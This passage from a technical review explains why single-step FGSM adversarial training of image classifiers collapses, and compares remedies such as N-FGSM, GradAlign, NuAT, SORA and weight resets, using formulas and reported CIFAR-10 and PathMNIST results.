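A much smaller network shows how this can happen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 10/255. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3 pixels, that slides across the image. At each position, the network computes a weighted sum and passes it to a ReLU unit. This network failed around epoch 6, when PGD accuracy and gradient alignment again dropped at the same time.

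After the failure, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector known for amplifying fine-grained noise. Its weights kept growing until training ended. On an unaltered image, most of its sums were negative, so most of its ReLU units were off, but adding a little random noise turned nearly half of them on.

This matters because only units that are on contribute to the input gradient. For a network with a single filter and equal output weights, the gradient alignment works out as

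$$\frac{\text{units on both with and without noise}}{\sqrt{(\text{units on without noise})\times(\text{units on with noise})}}.$$

Suppose 2 of 100 units are on for the unaltered image and 50 are on for the noisy image, including the original 2. The alignment is then $2/\sqrt{2\times 50}=0.2$. FGSM would compute its perturbation from only the original 2 units.

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the noisy filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the failure. This is stronger evidence than the simultaneous drop because it shows that the filter caused the loss of linearity.

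In deep networks, the cause is more spread out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find any particular filters responsible in ResNet-18. Pan took the groups of weights that had changed most in a failed network and restored their values from before the failure. This raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network.

Gradient alignment also helps explain why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 in a one-layer network with random initial weights and very many filters and image patches, and that it is close to 1 for small radii. In ResNet-18, it started at 0.85. Training therefore begins with a nearly linear loss, for which FGSM is a good attack, but this doesn't explain why training later destroys that linearity.

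### Does the random start help by shortening the perturbation?

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every entry by exactly $\epsilon$, so it produces only corners of the allowed set. With a random start, it also produces points inside the set.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training only on corners of the allowed perturbation region causes the failure. They trained with PGD-10 but pushed every entry of the final perturbation out to $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, which puts it at a corner, as with plain FGSM. Robust accuracy averaged 50.64% over five runs, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 and 0.00% for plain FGSM. So training on corners isn't harmful in itself, provided that the attack finds corners where the loss is high.

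They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average. Consider one entry that starts at a random point between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and then moves up by $\alpha$. If it passes $\epsilon$, clipping returns it to $\epsilon$. The average square of its final value is

$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\left(\int_{\alpha-\epsilon}^{\epsilon}u^2\,du+\alpha\epsilon^2\right)=-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}.$$

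The integral covers the starting points that don't need clipping, and $\alpha\epsilon^2$ covers those that do. Moving down gives the same result by symmetry. For an image with $d$ entries, the expected Euclidean length is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}},$$

and for large images it is very close to this bound. Plain FGSM always produces a length of $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$.

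With Wong and colleagues' recommended step, $\alpha=1.25\,\epsilon$, the second square root is about $0.89\,\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=8/255$ this is 7.1/255, so the random start shortens the perturbation about as much as cutting plain FGSM's step from 8/255 to 7/255. With $\alpha=2\epsilon$ the formula gives exactly $\epsilon$, so the random start doesn't shorten the perturbation. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that a random start with a step of 16/255 ($2\epsilon$) fails completely.

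The perturbation's length matters because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of that length. Reducing the length to $0.89\,\epsilon$ reduces the square by 21%.

If this explanation is right, a shorter step without randomness should work just as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained three versions at a radius of 8/255 and stopped each run before it failed.

| Training attack | Robust accuracy (50-step PGD, 10 restarts) |
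|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35% |
| Plain FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35% |
| FGSM with random start, step 10/255 | 45.60% |

The shorter step matched the random start to within a quarter of a percentage point, which is good evidence that randomness isn't necessary at this radius.

However, length can't be the whole explanation. N-FGSM, a later method by de Jorge and colleagues, starts from noise twice as large as the radius, takes a full step of $\epsilon$ and doesn't clip the result back to the allowed set. Averaging as in the lemma gives a typical length per entry of $\sqrt{4/3+1}\,\epsilon\approx1.53\,\epsilon$, about 1.5 times that of plain FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues point out that shorter perturbations can't account for N-FGSM's success, and in their tests it reached 48.73% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. Its step is the same size as plain FGSM's, so the noise must contribute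 something besides shortening.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion got a contrary result on ImageNet. At a radius of 6/255, training with a random start failed after 3 epochs, while plain FGSM didn't. They didn't have the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds, so this may be chance.

### Overfitting to a fixed perturbation size

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (2021), Kim, Lee and Lee found that the loss becomes distorted along the direction of the one-step perturbation. A network can then correctly classify the input at the end of the step but misclassify inputs partway along it.

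Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. They trained networks at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and tested them with attacks of other sizes. The table compares the failed FGSM-trained network with one trained on PGD-10.

| Size of test attack | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
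| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

The PGD-trained network gets steadily worse as the attack grows. The FGSM-trained network does far worse at 3/255 than at 5/255, even though the larger attack moves each image further in the same direction. So this network's loss is high close to the image and low further away. PGD can stop where the loss is high, but a full FGSM step passes over that region.

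The network has apparently fitted a band of attack sizes rather than exactly 8/255, the size it trained on. It is much more accurate at 5/255 than at 9/255, although 9/255 is closer to the training size. The band depends on the training radius. Teymourian and colleagues found that larger radii move the peak in FGSM accuracy towards larger attacks, and smaller radii make the peak sharper.

This explanation also suggests why training would destroy linearity. FGSM training measures the loss only at the end of one step of known length. A network can reduce that loss by becoming robust throughout the allowed set, which is difficult, or by lowering the loss only near the end of the step. PGD training largely removes the second option, because the attack would find the places where the loss is still high.

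### Abnormal adversarial examples

Once the loss is distorted in this way, an FGSM step can lower it, as in the earlier example where a full step reduced the loss from 0 to −1. Researchers call the resulting input an abnormal adversarial example.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that training on these examples further distorts the boundary between classes, which in turn produces more of them. This feedback loop could explain why the collapse is so fast. Lin also reports that suppressing the examples can prevent the collapse.

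They probably don't start the process, though. Teymourian and colleagues tracked how many there were batch by batch during FGSM training, and the number began to rise only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had diverged. Gradient alignment had begun to fall earlier.

### Does variety help or not?

Teymourian and colleagues conclude from epsilon overfitting that one-step training needs more varied perturbations. This appears to conflict with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, in which PGD restricted to corners worked as well as ordinary PGD.

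The two findings are compatible because PGD can change direction if the loss starts to fall, whereas FGSM can't. If the FGSM step always has the same length, the network can learn to classify images correctly at the end of the step without learning to do so at points along the way. Varying the length puts some training images at those points, which can partly make up for a poor attack, though a good attack such as PGD doesn't need this variety.

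Teymourian and colleagues' own experiments offer only limited support for variety itself. Their method, SORA, sets a maximum step size from the measured curvature of the loss, then draws a random step up to that maximum for each entry of the image. They tested the method with each of these parts removed in turn on PathMNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Removing the random draw lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the curvature-based maximum lowered it to 17.23%. Adjusting the step to the shape of the loss therefore mattered far more than randomising it, at least on these images.

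Their tests of N-FGSM on PathMNIST support the same conclusion. With the amount of noise held constant, reducing the step size improved accuracy under PGD-10 each time.

| Step size in N-FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST |
|---|---|
| 2ε | 1.15% |
| ε | 18.84% |
| 0.75ε | 27.61% |
| 0.5ε | 37.08% |

The noise was the same in all four runs, so this improvement came from the shorter step. Randomness and step length both seem to matter, and how much each contributes may depend on the data.

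### Can the failure be predicted?

Gradient alignment requires an extra gradient at a random point, which makes it expensive to monitor throughout training. Teymourian and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure called PertAlign, for perturbation alignment:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x'+\delta,y)\big).$$

Here $x'$ is the image after the random start and $\delta$ is the one-step perturbation. The attack already computes the first gradient, and the backward pass for the weight update can also compute the second with almost no extra computation.

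PertAlign is linked to the curvature of the loss. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$,

$$1-\text{PertAlign}\ \approx\ \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\left\|h_{\perp g}\right\|^2,\qquad h=\frac{Hv}{\|g\|},$$

where $g$ is the input gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. Only $h_{\perp g}$, the part of $h$ perpendicular to the gradient, counts, because a change along the gradient alters its length but not its direction. The misalignment grows with the square of the step, so doubling the step makes it four times as large. If PertAlign is low, the second step of PGD would go in a very different direction from the first, and Teymourian and colleagues take this as a sign that the step should be shorter.

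In their FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated at about batch 3,825. That is only 50 batches of warning, about an eighth of an epoch, but it is enough for software to react automatically. Their detailed plot shows ordinary gradient alignment beginning to fall at the same batch, although they describe PertAlign as the earliest available signal. PertAlign's real advantage is that it takes little compute.

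Pan found a longer warning period in a different training setup. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robustness collapsed only afterwards. This can all happen within one epoch, so researchers who test once per epoch see no reliable warning. When Pan applied two standard warning statistics to per-epoch records of 11 failed runs, they gave a signal in only 3. A large gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't a reliable sign either, because gaps of 15 percentage points also occur in healthy runs.

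### The role of the data

The same method at the same radius can work on one image dataset and fail on another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared performed about equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10, but only up to 4/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't fail at 2/255 or 4/255. Teymourian and colleagues tested N-FGSM with identical settings on two datasets, and its accuracy under PGD-10 was 48.73% on CIFAR-10 but 18.84% on PathMNIST.

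Teymourian and colleagues attribute PathMNIST's difficulty to its finer textures, more similar classes and unequal class sizes. Comparing it with other datasets can't show which property is responsible, because the datasets differ in many ways at once.

In a more controlled experiment, described in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues modified ordinary images by adding patterns that helped a network identify the class but weren't enough to make it robust. One-step training failed at smaller radii on these images than on the originals. The patterns were the only change, so the data can contribute to the failure. The experiment doesn't show that the natural features of CIFAR-10 cause the failure in the same way.

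Lin gives a related explanation, in which the network comes to depend on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", parts of its computation that defeat the training attack without providing real robustness. On this view, easily exploited features make the network more likely to depend on these shortcuts, which would fit both the induced failures and the differences between image collections.

### Do the weights drift?

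Pan instead asks why training doesn't undo the damage once it has begun, and proposes that the training loss hardly changes in the direction the weights move, so the updates don't push them back.

To test this, Pan used a running average of the network's weights, which the training software updates at every step. In 12 pairs of saved networks from around the time of the failure, 6 from before it and 6 from after, Pan moved step by step from the average to the current weights:

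$$w(a)=\bar w+a\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le a\le 1,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average and $w$ the current weights. At each point Pan recomputed the training attack and measured both the training loss and accuracy under PGD-10.

Along every path, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Along the six paths from after the failure, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, mostly beyond $a=0.6$. So a path with nearly constant training loss connects the robust and failed networks. Pan concludes that random noise in training moves the weights out of the robust region, and nothing brings them back.

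The averaged network, meanwhile, kept its PGD-10 accuracy at 44% to 46% throughout the event, partly because it changes slowly. Each update combines 99.95% of the old average with 0.05% of the new weights, so the most recent 100 batches together contribute less than 5% of the average, and it lags behind a change that takes 75 batches. The average can still collapse later. In 4 of 11 failed CIFAR-10 runs, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the network itself, and in the other 7 it lasted to the end of training. It eventually collapsed in all 9 failed CIFAR-100 runs for which Pan could recover the record.

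A more serious difficulty is that random wandering doesn't describe the case Pan measured. The mathematical argument assumes that the drift has no persistent direction, but Pan acknowledges that in plain FGSM training the drift is biased and eventually moves the average too. Something in plain FGSM training must therefore be pushing the weights towards failure. A flat training loss doesn't explain that push, though it may explain why the weights don't return.

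The study is also a preprint by a single author, who calls its propositions informal. Its detailed measurements come from a few runs of one network on one dataset. They are the closest available record of the collapse, but other groups need to repeat them.

### How the explanations fit together

Most of these accounts describe different parts of one process. The network learns to lower the loss near the end of a fixed step, which makes the loss nonlinear inside the allowed set. FGSM then produces perturbations that are harmless or even helpful to the network, and training on them makes the loss more nonlinear. This happens more easily with longer steps, which leave more room for the loss to bend, and on datasets with features that the network can exploit.

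The accounts still make different predictions:

- If linearity is what matters, any method that keeps the gradient nearly constant should prevent failure, even with full-size, non-random steps. GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment, does this on CIFAR-10.
- If only length mattered, long perturbations should always be worse than short ones, which N-FGSM contradicts.
- If a fixed size is to blame, a failed network should be vulnerable to smaller steps in the same direction, as Teymourian and colleagues found.
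- If the data matter, changing the images alone should bring on the failure, as in Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiment.
- If the weights drift along a flat direction, the training loss should hardly change as robustness collapses.

The last prediction conflicts with the idea of a shortcut. If the network has found an easier way to defeat the training attack, the training loss should fall. It appears to do so in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results: FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse, and the FGSM loss fell in their four-filter network.

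Part of the disagreement may come from how Pan measured the loss. Pan used label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability below 1. Under the usual definition, Pan's setting of 0.4 makes the CIFAR-10 target 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the other nine. A network that matches these targets exactly still has a loss of about 1.44, while one that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.9, a change of 7.5% is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range between those two values. A change that looks small as a percentage could therefore be a substantial reward for taking the shortcut.

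Pan's paths also start from the averaged weights rather than from the network just before the collapse. Repeating the measurement without label smoothing, between the last healthy network and the first failed one, would be a fairer test of whether training pushes the weights into failure or merely lets them drift there.

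## What keeps one-step training from failing?

Researchers have tried to prevent catastrophic overfitting by changing the attack's starting point, the training loss, the attack's step or the network's weights. Several of these remedies work well on CIFAR-10 and add little computation. Far fewer work on unfamiliar images without retuning, which can take longer than the multi-step training the remedies were meant to replace.

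Many of the scores below come from Teymourian and colleagues, who ran eleven earlier single-step methods on the same networks to promote their own method, SORA. The earlier methods might have scored higher if their original developers had run them.

### Wider noise and stored starting points

N-FGSM comes from *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge and colleagues, 2022). With noise $\eta$ between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ in every entry, its perturbation is

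$$\delta=\eta+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big).$$

N-FGSM doesn't clip the perturbation, so an entry can move by up to $3\epsilon$, or 24/255 at the usual radius, and the network trains partly on larger perturbations than it will be tested on. N-FGSM takes two passes per update, like FGSM, and stores nothing.

Leaving out the clipping keeps the attack at full strength. With Wong and colleagues' random start and step of $1.25\,\epsilon$, clipping shortens the step for 62.5% of the perturbation's entries. Teymourian and colleagues instead emphasise variety, noting that doubling the noise range in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions makes the space of starting points $2^{3072}$ times larger. This argument is weak by itself, because a larger space needn't contain more useful perturbations.

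N-FGSM works at radii where a plain random start fails. In Teymourian and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD-10 fell gradually from 66.44% at a radius of 4/255 to 29.23% at 16/255. But on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, it collapsed to 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack.

FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), starts from a stored perturbation $\delta_0$, much as ATTA does. It also adds a penalty to the loss,

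$$\lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x+\delta_0)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ gives the network's logits, the scores for each class before it converts them into probabilities. The penalty discourages the network from giving very different answers at the start and the end of the step. A network that resists only perturbations of one exact size does just that.

For CIFAR-10, the stored perturbations take up only about 0.6 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, far less than ImageNet would need.

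Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, reduce the storage by starting from universal perturbations, each of which causes errors on many images. This hardly affects robustness on CIFAR-10. In the benchmark results that Pan reprints, three versions of the method score between 49.44% and 49.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.89% for FGSM-PGI.

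### Penalties that keep the loss nearly linear

A random start doesn't close the gap to PGD at large radii, even if training stops before the collapse. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% robust accuracy for FGSM with a random start and 30.65% for PGD-10. Since FGSM is exact for a linear loss, they proposed making the loss more linear. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment:

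$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big).$$

GradAlign uses the cosine between the input gradients at the image and at a random point nearby. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, it was the only fast method that both never collapsed and remained highly robust at large radii. Its results were close to those of PGD-10.

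The penalty takes a lot of computation and memory because it contains input gradients. To reduce it, the training software must calculate how those gradients change with each weight, which means differentiating the result of a backward pass. The software must also keep the intermediate results in memory. Teymourian and colleagues estimate that GradAlign needs about three times as much memory as FGSM.

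GradAlign also failed on PathMNIST, where Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1.0 and the best gave 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10. This may be because GradAlign measures curvature towards random points, while the loss usually curves more in the direction of an attack. A network could then be fairly linear in most directions but not in the one FGSM takes.

ELLE, short for efficient local linearity enforcement, avoids differentiating gradients. Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*. It draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ from the allowed region around an image, picks a random point $x_c=(1-t)\,x_a+t\,x_b$ between them, and adds the penalty

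$$\lambda\,\big|L(x_c)-(1-t)\,L(x_a)-t\,L(x_b)\big|^2 .$$

If the loss is linear, its value at $x_c$ lies on the straight line between its values at the two ends, and the penalty is zero. If the loss has a constant second derivative $c$ along a segment of length $D$, its value at $x_c$ differs from that line by $\tfrac12\,t(1-t)\,|c|\,D^2$, so more curvature means a larger penalty.

ELLE's penalty needs only loss values, but for three extra points per image. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests, ELLE took twice as long as SORA and used three times as much memory. The penalty can also reach about $10^{20}$, which often caused numerical overflow on WideResNet, a network with wider layers. On PathMNIST, ELLE had 34.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, much better than GradAlign.

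### Penalties on changes in the output

Other methods leave the shape of the loss alone and penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The most influential is NuAT, or nuclear-norm adversarial training, from *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2021). For a batch of images $X$ and their perturbed versions $X'$, its loss is

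$$L(\theta,X,Y)+\lambda\,\big\|f(X')-f(X)\big\|_*.$$

The difference $f(X')-f(X)$ is a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. NuAT includes the same term in the loss that the attack maximises.

For a given overall size, the nuclear norm penalty is lowest when the differences all lie in one direction. Singular values of 5 and 0 give the same overall size as 3 and 4, since $5^2=3^2+4^2$, but they add up to 5 instead of 7. The penalty therefore encourages differences concentrated in a few directions, whereas Pan describes it as penalizing them.

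NuAT can be very robust, but it is sensitive to the network and the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues measured 45.90% accuracy under AutoAttack with PreActResNet-18, the highest of any one-step method they ran on that network. But with ResNet-18, which differs only in the order of operations within each block, they measured an average of 18.60%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across three runs. They also had to reduce $\lambda$ from 4 to 1 on datasets with many classes to keep training from collapsing. Pan found the same problem with a related loss on CIFAR-100, where a nuclear-norm weight of 4 gave 11.2% and a weight of 1 gave about 26%.

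AAER acts only on abnormal adversarial examples, the perturbed images whose loss is lower than before the attack's step. Lin, Yu and Liu introduced it in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2023). If $n$ of the $m$ images in a batch are abnormal, it adds

$$\lambda_1\,\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2\,A+\lambda_3\max(D_{\text{abnormal}}-D_{\text{normal}},\,0)\Big).$$

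Here $A$ is the average fall in loss on the abnormal images, and each $D$ is the average squared change in the logits over the step. AAER reuses outputs that training computes anyway, so it needs no extra passes.

When a batch has no abnormal examples, the whole penalty is zero, and the version that Teymourian and colleagues tested is just N-FGSM. This probably explains why the two methods often have the same scores. For example, PreActResNet-18 reached 48.15% accuracy under AutoAttack with both methods on TissueMNIST, a collection of greyscale kidney-cell images. The penalty may also come too late, since in FGSM training abnormal examples became more common only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had diverged.

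Stronger penalties caused a different failure. Teymourian and colleagues tried ten combinations of AAER's settings on PathMNIST, and with six of them the network scored exactly 18.64% on both clean and perturbed images. It had learned to label every image with the most common class, which made it useless as a classifier even though no perturbation could change its answers.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation may contain information about the label. A network that relies on this information would do well against FGSM without becoming robust. LIET, from *Mitigating catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training via label information elimination* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025), aims to remove it. LIET is one of the strongest one-step methods in the results that Pan reprints, with 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 26.64% on CIFAR-100.

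### Which entries to move

FGSM moves every entry of an image by the same amount, even where the gradient is almost zero. A gradient that small can easily change sign during the step, in which case the move lowers the loss.

Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) proposed two methods to keep one-step training from failing. ZeroGrad leaves an entry unchanged if its gradient is below a threshold. MultiGrad computes the gradient from several random starts, usually three, and changes only the entries whose gradient has the same sign each time. ZeroGrad needs no extra passes, but its threshold depends on the data. Teymourian and colleagues tried five thresholds on PathMNIST, and none gave more than 16.42% accuracy under PGD-10. MultiGrad is less sensitive to its settings and reached 24.94% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, but it runs the attack on three copies of every batch. On CIFAR-10, MultiGrad's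 accuracy under PGD-10 was 36.65% at a radius of 12/255 and zero at 16/255.

Changing the norm has a similar effect without a threshold. For a linear loss, the best perturbation of size $r$ in the ℓp norm is

$$\delta_i=r\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

When $p=\infty$, $q=1$, so the bracket has no effect and the formula reduces to FGSM. When $p=2$, every entry moves in proportion to its gradient. For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), with the perturbation scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, FGSM gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), $p=3$ gives about (0.1, −0.063, 0.045), and $p=2$ gives (0.1, −0.04, 0.02).

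Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) proposed choosing $p$ automatically during training, based on how concentrated the gradient is in a few entries. When it is concentrated, most of the entries that FGSM changes have very small gradients, so a lower $p$ should help most.

### How far to move

Kim, Lee and Lee found that a failed network can misclassify images partway along the FGSM step. Their method therefore tests several points along the step and trains on the one where the network does worst. Each point tested requires a forward computation, and the method can miss a worse point between them.

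ATAS, from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022), gives each image its own step size. It keeps a running average $v_i$ of the squared length of image $i$'s input gradient and uses the step

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i}},$$

where $\gamma$ and $c$ are constants, so images with steeper losses get shorter steps. ATAS stores data for the whole training set, and Teymourian and colleagues couldn't fit it on their graphics processor for Tiny-ImageNet. It also did badly at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD-10 was 41.91% at 8/255 but only 12.08% at 12/255.

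SORA estimates the best step from the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the input gradient at the start of the step, $p$ its signs and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is quadratic, a step of size $\alpha$ changes it by

$$\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp .$$

When the loss curves downwards, this is largest at $\alpha^*=-\|g\|_1/(p^{\top}Hp)$. Computing $H$ would take far too long, but the gradient $g'$ at the end of the step contains the same information, because $g'=g+\alpha Hp$ for a quadratic loss. Substituting this gives

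$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. It is 1 if the slope hasn't changed, 0 if the step ends at the peak, and negative if the step goes past it. In the earlier example, the loss is $2\delta-3\delta^2$, and a full step from 0 to 1 changes the slope from 2 to −4. So $r=-2$ and $\alpha^*=1/3$, which is where that loss peaks.

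Training already computes $g'$ as part of the weight update, but only after the attack has taken its step. SORA therefore uses it to set the step for later batches. It keeps a running average $v$ of the ratio, which starts at 0.99, and does the following for each batch:

1. Add uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to the images and compute the input gradient there.
2. For every entry, draw a step size at random between 0 and $\alpha^*$, and move the entry that far in the direction of the gradient's sign. Clip the images to the valid brightness range, but don't clip the perturbation to $\epsilon$.
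3. Run a pass on the perturbed images, which gives both the weight gradient and $g'$, and update the weights.
4. Set $\alpha^*$ for the next batch to $0.02/(1-v)$, up to a maximum of $2\epsilon$. If $v$ is 1 or more, use the maximum.
5. Move $v$ one twentieth of the way towards the ratio $r$ from this batch.

SORA takes two passes per update and uses about as much memory as FGSM. Its running average mostly reflects about the last twenty batches, so it should change fast enough to respond to a collapse like the one Pan recorded, which took about 75 batches.

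At a radius of 8/255 the maximum step is about 0.063, so SORA shortens its step only when $v$ falls below 0.68. On CIFAR-10 this almost never happens after the first few batches, and SORA then becomes another way of adding noise without clipping, like N-FGSM. The two methods performed similarly with PreActResNet-18. SORA reached 43.83% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.90% on clean images, while N-FGSM reached 43.95% and 79.05%.

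On PathMNIST, where the step does keep changing, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.88% on clean images, compared with 1.90% and 74.86% for N-FGSM. But Teymourian and colleagues had used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's settings, the constant 0.02 and the rate at which $v$ changes, so it wasn't a fully independent test. Raising the constant to 0.05 reduced accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 19.90%. With the larger constant, the step doesn't shorten until $v$ falls below about 0.2, which is apparently too late.

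The datasets on which Teymourian and colleagues didn't tune SORA are better evidence, and they gave mixed results. On 100 classes of ImageNet, SORA beat N-FGSM by 18.56% to 15.52% under AutoAttack and by nearly 8 percentage points in clean accuracy, though each figure comes from a single run. N-FGSM was slightly more robust on TissueMNIST (48.15% against 47.06%) and also beat SORA on Tiny-ImageNet with WideResNet (16.58% against 14.31%). SORA never collapsed in these tests, but the claim that it matches or beats the best fast methods in every setting is too strong.

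The same derivation works for other norms. An ℓ2 version uses the gradient itself instead of its signs, and reached 53.72% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5.

### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy lets the network start to fail and then restores it. During the collapse Pan recorded, the running average of the weights stayed robust after the network itself had failed, so a reset to the average could undo the damage. The rule has three parts:

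1. After every epoch, measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 images held out from training.
2. If it is more than 8 percentage points below the best value so far, replace the weights with their running average.
3. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and make no more than five in total.

The resets take almost no extra computation because Pan already measures PGD-10 accuracy after each epoch to decide which version of the network to keep.

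However, the rule works only if the average stays robust, which requires a suitable training method. When Pan applied it to plain FGSM training, the result was 38.34% under AutoAttack, about what the averaged network achieves without any resets. Pan therefore designed a new loss to go with it:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\,\big\|f(X')-f(X)\big\|_*+m\,\big\|f(x')-f(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $x'$ is the perturbed image and $B$ is the batch size. The second term comes from NuAT, and the third resembles FGSM-PGI's penalty but compares the perturbed image with the clean one. The attack starts from noise of $\pm\epsilon/2$ in every entry and takes one full FGSM step, with clipping. Each update needs three forward passes. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 hours for PGD.

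On CIFAR-10, four runs with the reset rule averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none collapsed. Without the rule, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5%, while the other two averaged 50.67%. The rule may therefore prevent collapse, but it doesn't improve robustness in runs that wouldn't have collapsed anyway.

The evidence that the rule helps is thin. It triggered in only one of the four runs, where it reset the weights three or four times (Pan's text and table differ). Another run survived with a random seed that had led to collapse without the rule, even though the rule never triggered. Pan notes elsewhere that adding measurements during training can change which seeds collapse, so some of the difference between the runs with and without the rule is probably luck.

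Pan also cautions that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. At that rate, the chance of four runs without a collapse would be $(1-0.53)^4$, or about 5%. The collapse rate without the rule was 50%, so these four runs alone can't show that the rule lowers it.

Controlled runs with a single seed provide better evidence. With a threshold of 8 points, the network recovered and finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, training was identical up to the collapse, but the reset came an epoch later and the network finished at 7.94%, because by then the collapse had degraded the average too much. Pan also reset the weights at epoch 18 regardless of accuracy, and the network reached 49.99%, which suggests that the reset itself caused the recovery.

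Pan chose a threshold of 8 points because the drop never exceeded 6.5 in 600 epochs of healthy training and was at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of every collapse. Setting the threshold too low seems safer than setting it too high. A threshold of 5 gave the same results as 8, and a threshold of 3 caused several unnecessary resets but still left all three runs at about 50%.

The rule can't work when a collapse doesn't lower accuracy on the held-out images. In one failed run, accuracy on these images under 10-step PGD stayed at 59.2%, while accuracy on the test images under 50-step PGD fell to 25.6%.

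On CIFAR-100, Pan's method reached 27.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.51 points above LIET and 0.25 points above PGD training with weight averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reached 20.47%, 0.59 points above LIET. The reset never triggered in these runs, so the improvements come from the new loss.

### The hidden cost of retuning

Published training times usually cover one run with settings that already work. The table shows results from Teymourian and colleagues, who trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST with largely the same settings. Memory is relative to FGSM.

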